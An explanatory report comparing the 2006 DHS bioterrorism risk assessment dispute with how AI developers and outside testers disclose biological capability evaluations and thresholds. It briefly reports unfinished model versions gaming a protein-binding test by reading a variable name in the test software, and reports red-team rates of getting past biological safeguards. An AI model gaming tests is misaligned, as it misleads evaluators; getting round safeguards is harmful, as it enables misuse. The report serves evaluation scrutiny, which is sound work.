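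The actual error was smaller than this. DHS wrote that the chances of stopping an attack depended only on where the agent was produced, not on which agent it was. The error therefore cancels exactly if all agents have the same mix of domestic and foreign production. In the worst case, where attackers produce one agent only domestically and another only abroad, two agents of equal risk would appear to account for 56% and 44% of their combined risk.

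The defence has a second gap, which DHS didn't discuss. The faulty multiplier applied only when a group chose to attack again. In the committee's table of stages, adapted from the classified report, that choice and the choice of target both depend on the first stage, which concerns the terrorist group and how often it attacks. The choice of agent depends on the target, so some agents could be more closely associated than others with groups that attack repeatedly. In the extreme case, if two agents posed equal risks but one was used only by groups that attack again and the other only by groups that don't, the error would change their shares of their combined risk to 68% and 32%.

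The real mixes were presumably much less lopsided, and DHS described the uncertainty around each agent's risk as large. An error of this size could have swapped agents with similar risks, but it is unlikely to have moved one from the bottom of the list to the top. In May 2007 DHS wrote that the mistake had no effect on the reported shares and that it did not expect the ranking to have changed. Its 2008 rebuttal claimed no impact "whatsoever". Of these statements, only the cautious one about the ranking is consistent with the public documents.

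The two disputes are connected because normalization hid the doubling. If an official had asked for absolute risks, the chart would have included a multiplier about twice as large as it should have been for every group that attacked repeatedly.

The committee also disliked how DHS applied the multiplier. If two independent attacks each have an even chance of killing nobody or 100 people, together they kill 0, 100 or 200, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Doubling the deaths from one attack gives 0 or 200 with equal probability. The average is 100 either way, but doubling makes the extremes more likely. DHS answered that it had multiplied the frequency of attacks, not the deaths per attack. That is legitimate as long as readers know that the risk curves describe single attacks.

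A broader objection was that every probability in the tree would change after a real attack, because the country would be on alert. DHS said it had allowed for this by multiplying the chance of getting past the authorities by 0.9 at each of three points, which lowers a later attack's chance of success to about 0.7 of its original value. The committee doubted any such adjustment could work and recommended dropping the stage. For 2008, DHS asked intelligence analysts to estimate the number of successful attacks directly, which made the formula unnecessary.

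### Sampling the branch probabilities

The committee's second mathematical criticism was about how Battelle set the probabilities in the 500 versions of the event tree. At each branching point, the probabilities must add up to 1. According to the National Research Council, Battelle gave each outcome its own curve of possible probabilities, drew from the curves one after another, and set the last probability to whatever was left over. The committee objected that this method ignored the last outcome's curve and did not properly represent how the probabilities depend on one another.

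DHS denied doing this. It said Battelle had drawn the values from its chain of yes-or-no splits, in which the probabilities always add up to 1. That procedure implies the kind of joint distribution the committee had asked for. DHS had quoted the relevant pages of the classified report to the committee's chair and a second member in April 2007, and said they had found the explanation clear.

If Battelle did what DHS described, there was no error. But the formula for B in the explanation DHS sent is wrong. It multiplies the draw for B by the draw for A, when it should multiply by one minus the draw for A. If the experts' averages were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, B would get about 0.47 instead of 0.2, and C would be negative. This is probably another typing mistake, because the accompanying text describes the procedure correctly and a program that used the formula would soon produce impossible probabilities.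 The mistake helps explain why careful readers had trouble working out the method from the documents.

The committee and DHS also disagreed about Latin hypercube sampling, the technique for spreading the 500 draws evenly. The committee suggested that the method might not give reliable percentiles in a sample of this size and could make the estimates more variable, not less. DHS answered that the method is unbiased but conceded that it had not checked whether 500 draws were enough to give the usual gain in precision. Neither side showed that the sampling had distorted a result.

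The committee proved that an agent's average risk depends only on the average of each probability, so it recommended that Battelle ask experts for single numbers instead of curves. In the previous section's worked example, a probability of 0.3 for outcome B gave a risk of 16.4. If the experts instead think 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the risk is either 6.8 or 26, and the average is still 16.4.

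DHS accepted the mathematics but rejected the recommendation. It argued that a single number would hide that the risk might be 6.8 or 26, and that officials had used such ranges to decide which agents they could tell apart. The committee thought that the assessment made no use of the information beyond its average. DHS replied that the first figure in the results chapter was a set of risk curves built from that information, and that 83 pages of an appendix drew on similar curves. The committee had itself urged DHS to communicate uncertainty to decision makers. DHS had the stronger case on this point, if its description of the classified report is accurate.

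### The disease model

In its tenth recommendation, the committee advised DHS to simplify its model of how infections spread, because the available data could not support so much detail. DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. On 9 February 2007, DHS had shown the committee a design for the 2008 assessment, in which a single epidemic model would cover every agent. The 2006 assessment had used an epidemic model for only the six contagious agents, and the recommendation did not mention the method for the other 22 agents, including anthrax.

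DHS traced the mistake to Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist whose email the committee had paraphrased. He had arrived late at the February meeting and wrote that he had been exposed to the work for only an hour.

The published documents support DHS on the main point. The National Research Council listed the detailed epidemic model among the work undertaken for the 2008 assessment. Battelle's slides from August 2006, which DHS released, also present the model's new software as a planned improvement and compare it with the existing program.

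The advice may still have been good. DHS had asked the committee to recommend improvements, and a design is easier to change before it is finished. The interim report had already warned that finer detail could give a false impression of precision. But a weakness in the plans for 2008 isn't evidence against the results DHS produced in 2006, and the committee treated it as such in its final verdict.

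### Terrorists who adapt

The committee's most important objection was to the model's design, not its arithmetic. Experts had supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices as fixed inputs, and the committee argued that the analysis should calculate them instead. If scientists discovered that an agent was much more harmful than they had thought, the model would raise the estimated deaths but not the probability that terrorists would choose that agent.

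In an invented example, an attacker can choose option X, with an expected loss of 50, or option Y, with an expected loss of 20. Experts put the probability of X at 0.8, so the risk is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20, or 44. A new defence cuts the loss from X to 5. If the probabilities stay fixed, the risk falls to 8, but if the attacker notices the defence and switches to Y, it falls only to 20. A model with fixed probabilities therefore overstates the defence's benefit, and this could lead officials to buy the wrong defence.

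The estimates of terrorists' choices also strongly influenced the results. According to the National Research Council, the three agents that experts thought terrorists were most likely to choose had a combined probability of about 80%. The committee wanted DHS to plot the selection probabilities next to the final risks, so that readers could see how much the experts' opinions about terrorists had determined the ranking. It noted that nobody could work out these probabilities from the executive summary.

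DHS objected to the committee's claim that the assessment ignored intelligent adversaries. It replied that the estimates came from intelligence analysts, who had some evidence of what terrorists do. According to DHS, Pollock had agreed with it at a meeting in February 2007, saying that an analyst's single probability might already reflect the adversary's reasoning. The final report did not mention his view.

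DHS also criticized the committee's proposed alternatives, decision models in which the attacker chooses whatever causes the most damage. DHS argued that even the US government, after years of work on computer models, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Terrorists would have to act on what they expected to happen, and nobody had data on those expectations. They might also have aims other than killing as many people as possible. In DHS's view, a model that gives attackers perfect knowledge becomes a worst-case analysis. The committee accepted part of this criticism, writing that its approach was not meant to predict what terrorists would do and would produce a conservative estimate of risk, meaning one that errs on the high side.

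Two analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt of the University of Southern California and Barry Ezell of the US Army, also supported DHS in a May 2008 letter to the Academies' president. According to the letter, which DHS published, five of the seven specialists they had polled agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees were useful tools for analysing terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about relying only on these tools and wanted to add other methods while keeping the probabilities.

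The letter is weaker evidence than it looks. Von Winterfeldt and Ezell defined probabilistic risk assessment broadly enough to include decision trees, which the committee favoured, so a specialist could agree with both them and most of the committee's advice. They also wrote that analysts must reassess the probabilities whenever the country introduces a new defence, which is close to the committee's central complaint. Von Winterfeldt was also an interested party, because he directed a research centre on terrorism risk that DHS supported. According to Battelle's slides from 2006, the centre's staff helped design the expert interviews for the next assessment.

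This dispute is about which simplification does less harm, so no document, classified or not, could settle it. Fixed probabilities are defensible for describing the risk at one moment, under existing defences, but they are a poor guide to how much a new defence would help unless the experts estimate them again for each option. A decision model accounts for the attacker's response, but the people building it have to assume the attacker's aims and knowledge, which nobody can observe. DHS said it had already budgeted for work on decision models, so the two sides agreed more about what to do next than about how to judge the 2006 results.

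### From "adequate but incomplete" to advice against use

DHS summed up the early 2007 interim report by quoting its phrase "adequate but incomplete". DHS could not see what had happened since then to justify the final report's advice against using the assessment for decisions.

The contrast is a little exaggerated, because the National Research Council committee already doubted in 2007 that the assessment could do what the White House wanted. Its interim report was mostly favourable about the method's technical basis, but the committee also wrote that the event-tree approach "does not fully support any of the components of risk analysis", and that the model gave officials no way to explore how different investments would change the risk.

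DHS's complaint has more force against the reasons the committee gave for its final verdict. The committee cited four of its 13 recommendations, together with mathematical and other errors. One recommendation, on the disease model, concerned plans for 2008. Another asked DHS to count economic, environmental and agricultural losses as well as deaths and illness. The committee had raised economic losses in its interim report and approved DHS's plan for estimating them. Omitting these losses narrowed the assessment but did not make its estimates of deaths wrong. The other two recommendations addressed serious problems, with normalization and adaptive terrorists, but the committee had known about both since August 2006.

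The charge of mathematical error was the most damaging, but there is little public evidence for it. The official description of the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) refers to mathematical and statistical mistakes that "have corrupted results". DHS admitted one mistake, which roughly doubled some absolute risks that DHS never reported and may have shifted the shares somewhat. The published chapter on the method contains no other error as serious. The classified report may contain others, but DHS invited the committee to identify them and said it could not find them in the draft.

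The advice not to use the assessment is easier to defend on other grounds. Officials wanted help deciding how to spend money. For that they needed absolute risks and some idea of how attackers would respond to new defences, and the 2006 assessment provided neither. Ranking agents was a more modest aim, and the errors the committee documented publicly don't show that the ranking was badly wrong. The committee's warning didn't distinguish between using the assessment to rank agents and using it to guide spending.

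DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. By then it had replaced the faulty formula and added economic and agricultural losses to the 2008 version, but it still reported relative risk.

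## What do AI developers publish about their biological tests, and what do they withhold?

Anyone can read a developer's system card on the day a model comes out, whereas the public had to wait until 2008 for a detailed account of the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. The cards also include the kind of information that DHS classified, such as scores and, in some cases, the score at which the developer would become concerned. They leave out most of the test questions, the models' answers on dangerous topics, and much of the reasoning that connects the scores to the developer's conclusions.

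### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes the company's biological tests one by one. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated 30 October, shows that OpenAI was still using the main tests, in this case for a version of Astra meant for biologists. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still divides the tests into two groups.

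The first group is for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns helping people with basic training make a known weapon. The second is for the Critical threshold, which concerns helping experts make a dangerous new one.

TroubleshootingBench belongs to the first group. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, 156 in all. In each question, the model has to work out why something went wrong. OpenAI had 12 other scientists answer the questions and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold". Astra scored 48.4%. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of about two of them, so a different 12 might have produced a different threshold.

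Four tests bear on the Critical threshold, and in each the model has to predict the results of experiments. For three of them, OpenAI obtained unpublished data from outside scientists so that the model could not have read the answers. Where OpenAI tested both the normal model and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests, the better of the two scores is given below.

| Test | Source of the data | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
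|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the working of a human protein | Velocity Bio, a biotechnology company | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain animal viruses enter cells | An unnamed academic | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next in viruses that infect bacteria | An unpublished experiment | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

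Readers can see how far Astra fell short of all four thresholds, but it is harder to judge whether OpenAI set them at the right levels. For the three new tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, whose individual answers it did not publish. It calls the thresholds preliminary and acknowledges that they were difficult to set. It reports no scores from human experts on these tasks, so readers can't tell whether a good virologist would score around 0.75 or far lower.

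The tests also stand in for more dangerous tasks. OpenAI points out that the cell-entry experiment is less relevant to a real threat than the design problem it represents. A low score is therefore only indirect evidence that the model could not help with those tasks.

OpenAI disclosed a flaw in a test it has now retired. The model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one ever did, but the model was not supposed to know that. Staff who read the transcripts found that some unfinished versions of the model had guessed there was only one from a variable name in the test software. An outsider with only the scores, 0% for Astra and 7.6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, could not have discovered this.

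### How refusals change a score

Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't reveal how much the model knows. OpenAI therefore publishes a second, "refusal-adjusted" score. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the adjustment counts every refusal as a correct answer. Doing so raised Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench from 48.4% to 63.5%.

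SecureBio, an outside tester of OpenAI's models, corrects for refusals differently. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) excludes refused questions from scores. A model that got 50 questions right and 30 wrong, and refused 20, would score 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Count them as right (OpenAI's adjustment) | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
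| Leave them out (SecureBio's correction) | 50 ÷ 80 | 62.5% |

OpenAI's figure is an upper limit because it counts every refused question as correct, and a model is unlikely to get them all right. SecureBio assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on the rest, which may be wrong if it refuses the hardest ones. The Astra card includes both kinds of score, and comparing them directly is misleading.

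Readers who see only raw scores can mistake a model's refusals for a lack of knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned numbers inside a model) as Astra, but OpenAI set it to refuse less. On a test of dangerous biological knowledge, Infobae reports, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Both scores were below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% until the company adjusted for refusals, which raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85%.

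### What SecureBio found

OpenAI's card includes SecureBio's results for Astra. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On World-Class Biology, a test of specialised knowledge, the card originally gave Astra 61.6%, against 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrected Astra's figure to 59.2% on 30 October, which widened the gap, because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the other models had not. Readers could not have spotted the mistake from the score alone, and they needed to know the test conditions to see why it mattered.

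OpenAI also reported SecureBio's test of whether a model can help someone evade the safety checks that companies run before manufacturing DNA. One of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted that it would work in practice. The card includes the score and the experts' doubt but omits the answer.

SecureBio's later work on GPT-6.2 Astra gives a better idea of what outside access can achieve. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI provided several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. In another, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that block dangerous conversations, so only the model's training could make it refuse. That version refused 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, while earlier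 models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had already blocked all the requests, so ordinary users were never meant to get the weaker protection.

OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical risks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi read OpenAI's results as a slight decline on the tests for the High level and a small net gain on those for the Critical level.

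### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a small uplift trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use a version of Claude without safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic measured the uplift as the ratio of these scores, about 2.5, rather than the difference of 38 percentage points.

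Anthropic estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it could not rule out the danger and introduced stronger protections. That was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on the internet group's score. If that group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 3.2, and the margin of error on its score was 13 points. Readers could work this out because Anthropic had published both groups' averages, but they could not check the marking because the participants' plans remained private.

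Google DeepMind publishes short model cards, such as the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), and longer reports on its safety framework. It describes the cards as a source of "essential information". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds for misuse and includes a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company explained that it derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the weapons threshold because the model's information, though accurate and occasionally usable, was generally not complete or detailed enough to give much help to attackers with modest resources.

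Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. The security company Gray Swan publishes its own tests of AI models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a version called Gemini 4 Neon from 18 November 2026. Gray Swan's attacks got past that model's biological safeguards in 6.2% of single attempts, compared with 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how well the safeguards resist attacks, not how much the models know.

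Two comparisons from 2025 found large differences between developers. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a table by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, credited Anthropic with more than ten chemical and biological tests and a high level of detail, and Google with a moderate level of detail. It found no such tests for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked individual tests against the STREAM reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test of Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

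The table below compares the three companies' disclosures. The Anthropic and Google columns rely largely on 2025 documents, so they are a better guide to how those companies report their tests than to what the newest models can do. "Summarized" means readers get a description or an overall result. A dash marks an item left out of the comparison.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and later models | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro and later models |
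|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Summarized: novices with known weapons, experts with new ones | Summarized: people with basic training and known weapons, capable teams and novel ones | Summarized: main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Test items | Published: numbers and most sources. Withheld: laboratory data, so that models cannot learn the answers | Published: names of more than ten tests. Summarized: the trial's task | Summarized: include a version of the Virology Capabilities Test |
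| Human baseline | Published for TroubleshootingBench; none reported for the Critical tests | Published for the uplift trial | Summarized |
| Scoring | Published: a measure for each test | Summarized for the uplift trial | — |
| Safeguards off? | Published: helpful-only version used for Critical tests | Published: yes, in the uplift trial | — |
| Raw results | Published: scores. Withheld: most answers | Published: group averages. Withheld: participants' plans | Summarized |
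| Threshold | Published: a score for each test. Summarized: the expert survey | Published: ratios for the uplift trial | Published: a definition |
| Who judged it, and how | Published: OpenAI; High but not Critical | Published: Anthropic; Claude Opus 5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons | Published: Google DeepMind; Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold |
| Outside testers' results | Published: SecureBio's scores | Summarized: red-teaming by the consultancy Deloitte | Published: Gray Swan's safeguard scores. Withheld: its questions, to keep them out of training data |

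Other developers have also adopted the format. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI promises to describe its methods and results for each risk it assesses, including weapons of mass destruction.

Outside testers supplied evidence, but none of them had a vote on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### The Mythos 5 judgement

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

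These statements are consistent, since a model might save a skilled team months of work on a known agent and still be of little use in designing a new one. But under the policy Anthropic had adopted in February, CB-2 meant, roughly, that a model could significantly help capable groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. Anthropic had already conceded that the model could significantly help capable groups, so the verdict depended on whether that help extended to weapons that destructive.

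In the card's summary, Anthropic gives no score to support either its belief that Mythos 5 provides significant uplift or its claim that the model had not crossed the threshold. Readers have some reason to believe the uplift claim, because it is an awkward admission for a company that wants to sell the model, but they can't tell from the summary how much help counts as significant. The threshold claim needs stronger evidence because it was convenient for Anthropic. A model above the threshold would have needed stronger protections.

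To check that claim, a reviewer would need to know what experts asked Mythos 5 about novel weapons, how it answered, and why the answers fell short. Developers withhold full transcripts of these exchanges as information hazards. Outsiders can therefore check the verdict against Anthropic's definition, but not against the model's answers.

OpenAI gives critics something more definite to dispute. For example, a virologist who thinks 0.75 is too high a bar for the cell-entry test can explain why and propose another number. This doesn't make OpenAI's verdict more accurate. Its tests are only loosely related to the danger, and a careful expert reading of real conversations may be better evidence.

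Later judgements build on the one from June. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. Comparing the two models saves work, but any mistake about Mythos 5 would weaken the comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on the scope of its redactions and another on an updated threshold for novel weapons, so anyone who compares Anthropic's verdicts over time has to check which version of the threshold applied to each.

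### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and academic partners. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, Jasper Götting and colleagues describe 322 questions about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. They wanted to test the know-how people pick up in the lab, which is hard to find in a textbook or with a search engine. Dozens of virologists with doctoral-level training contributed to the questions, some of which include an image, such as a photograph of a failed experiment.

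Each question comes with a list of statements, and the person or model has to select all the correct ones and no others. A partly correct selection earns no credit. A list of five statements allows 32 possible selections, so a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right.

For the human baseline, virologists answered questions chosen to match their own specialities and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio's latest report uses a slightly different figure, 21.6%. Either looks alarmingly low for experts, but the marking explains much of it. If every question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right would be

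0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.22

On the same assumptions, a model that scores 61% gets about 91% of the statements right. The model is still well ahead, but comparing 74% with 91% gives a more realistic idea of the gap than comparing 22% with 61%.

The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters off. They scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's fixed-question tests. GPT-6 Astra then reached 57.8%, and in the autumn SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A chart in SecureBio's report shows Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, at about the same level.

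SecureBio has also written a second version of the test that is harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts, such as clues in the wording. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same on both versions, so the shortcuts SecureBio removed cannot account for much of their lead over the experts. However, GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than earlier models on World-Class Biology and on a test of molecular biology.

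SecureBio does not post the questions online, to keep them away from attackers and out of training data. Developers and researchers have to ask SecureBio for access, but the public can read the paper and follow the scores on SecureBio's website. SecureBio says three companion tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology and specialised biology, are also non-public.

Restricted access makes it harder to tell whether two developers have run the same test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that companies reported different versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's system cards described a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, while the paper introducing the test describes 322. SecureBio's own scores are safer to compare because it tests models from several companies itself.

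### What the government institutes publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot tailor their models to its tests. It planned to publish some of its results and to leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

In May 2024 AISI published its first results, from a test of leading language models on more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions. Several models did about as well as people with doctorates, but AISI did not name them. In December 2025 its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended questions in these subjects. Readers could see how fast the field was moving, but they could not repeat the tests, and AISI did not say whether any particular model was safe to release.

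AISI and its American counterpart were more open in late 2024, when they jointly published tests of two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in biology and other subjects. The biology questions came from LAB-Bench, which is mostly public, so other researchers could try to repeat part of the work.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and was tasked with leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biological ones. Results can be unclassified and still not be published. CAISI's long report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 covered cybersecurity, software engineering and general science, but gave no results on help with biological weapons.

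AISI publishes more about hacking than about biology. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes AISI's results for a named model, including how the model performed on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI also disclosed that its experts needed six hours to find a general way around OpenAI's safeguards, and that it could not properly verify the final version. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI credits AISI with outside tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The card's section on biological capabilities names only SecureBio as an outside tester.

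AISI passes biological findings to developers. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the institute had sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses found while testing its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI could act on those reports, but the public had only the company's summary of them.

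## What have outsiders found wrong with AI biological tests, and what could they not check?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. The company judged that the model could help trained experts plan an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but could not give novices meaningful help. The judgement about novices mattered because OpenAI's policy at the time barred it from releasing a model that gave them such help until it had added safeguards.

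Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the evidence in a 2024 blog post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. OpenAI had released the model before finishing its laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti argued that a multiple-choice test could rule out the model being able to help novices only if the test was clearly easier than coaching a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed it. He concluded that none of the three met both conditions.

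### Scores without a human baseline

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Source of the expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 81% | about 79% | FutureHouse, which wrote the test |
| Unwritten know-how about biological threats | 69.1% | unknown | none |
| Planning work with DNA (Cloning Scenarios) | 39.4% | 60% | FutureHouse |

The first score is for the finished model and the other two are for a nearly finished version. OpenAI's system card had no expert score for ProtocolQA, but FutureHouse had published one with the benchmark. Righetti compared it with the model's score and found that the model did about as well as experts who could search the internet. OpenAI had cited this test as evidence that the model could not replace laboratory skills.

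Righetti could not do the same for the test of unwritten know-how, because neither OpenAI nor Gryphon, the consultancy that wrote the test, had published sample questions or an expert score. Hard tests often contain mistakes. Righetti noted that only 74% of the questions in one popular science benchmark had uncontroversially correct answers, and that only 43% of the virology questions in another were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar flaws, a score of 69% could already be as good as an expert's.

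The model scored well below the experts on the DNA test, but Righetti doubted that this was reassuring. FutureHouse had designed the questions to test whether AI could assist professional biologists, so a model that failed them might still help a beginner. The experts had also used specialised software that the model lacked. The US AI Safety Institute gave models such software in a pilot study and saw "no clear effect" on this test.

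Righetti noticed that four of OpenAI's five results on the DNA test were exactly 39.4%, and wondered whether the company had made a measurement error. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI used only the public questions. A single run of the full 41-question test cannot produce 39.4%, because 16 correct answers give 39.0% and 17 give 41.5%. But 13 out of 33 is 39.4%, and about 33 questions remain without the fifth that FutureHouse keeps private. With 33 questions, each is worth three percentage points, so similar models would often tie. OpenAI could have cleared this up by stating the number of questions, which would not have helped an attacker.

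Righetti also pieced together the results of an older test from three OpenAI documents. Novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% when they could also use GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o scored about 0% on its own. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the novice and solo tests. If it didn't, a model's solo score can be a very poor guide to how much it helps a person.

Righetti wrote that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and did not know whether OpenAI could either. He also gave the company credit for publishing enough detail about its tests for him to criticise them. Other developers had disclosed much less about their methods.

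OpenAI later changed its testing, though the post may not have been the reason. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British AI safety institutes tested the full o1 model before its release in December 2024 and shared their findings with OpenAI. By mid-2025 OpenAI had its own version of ProtocolQA, in which models wrote their answers instead of choosing from a list. OpenAI now classes its leading models as High for biological risk, so it no longer makes the claim Righetti disputed in 2024. But its claim that GPT-6 Astra is below the Critical threshold is similarly hard for readers to check, because it published no human scores for those tests.

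### A threshold that readers could not interpret

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compared what eight AI developers had published about their biological tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published it in June 2025. Ho and Berg found ten tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Meta had mentioned tests of Llama 4 but gave hardly any details. They found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

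Ho and Berg could assess the public benchmarks most fully, because they could read sample questions and the papers that introduced the tests. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than the others because it was designed to test practical know-how. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures with artificial mistakes added. It was unclear whether these resembled the mistakes people make in laboratories, and a person could simply look up the correct procedure.

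The published papers also helped them find a probable error in Anthropic's system card. The card described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, meaning that models had nearly reached the highest useful score, because Claude had passed the human experts' average. But the best score by any model was then 43.8%, which could be the ceiling only if more than half the questions were faulty. Ho and Berg thought that implausible after such a careful review. Later models scored higher, confirming that the test had not been saturated. A year later, however, Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems in one of its own benchmarks, so Ho and Berg's assumption about error rates was less safe than it had seemed.

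Ho and Berg had more trouble with Anthropic's uplift trial, because its upper threshold was five times the internet group's average of 25%, or 125%. If scores were capped at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. They could not tell whether there was a cap, because Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of possible scores. They also had to guess the formula for another figure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Their best guess was the gain divided by the score with the model, which gives 0.8 when that score is five times the internet group's.

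This may not have been a serious flaw in Anthropic's decision, because the trial's lower level, a ratio of 2.8, corresponds to a score of 70% and could be reached. But readers should not have to work out whether a threshold can be reached. Ho and Berg noticed the problem only because Anthropic had published a threshold for the trial. According to them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not then given clear thresholds for any individual test.

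Ho and Berg accepted that some details were too dangerous to publish, but doubted that this explained every omission. Publishing the range of a score, who did the red-teaming, or how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model would not tell anyone how to make a weapon. Without such details, they could do "little more than take what the labs say on trust". They saw a reason to withhold that trust, because a company that finds a dangerous capability has to add safeguards and accept delays.

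Outsiders also could not compare companies. They did not know how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial, although they considered it about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4. Outside testers had not provided this comparison, and the British institute had not named the models in its first results.

Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards. They thought the tests provided weak evidence that AI could help amateurs make weapons, but couldn't rule it out.

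### Knowledge on paper and skill in the laboratory

A test could have a clear threshold and a human baseline and still measure the wrong thing. Righetti had argued this in August 2024 in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay about what the head of an AI company could learn from a model's high scores in biology. Some people would take the scores as a warning that the model could teach a terrorist, while others would reply that it was repeating information anyone could find with a search engine.

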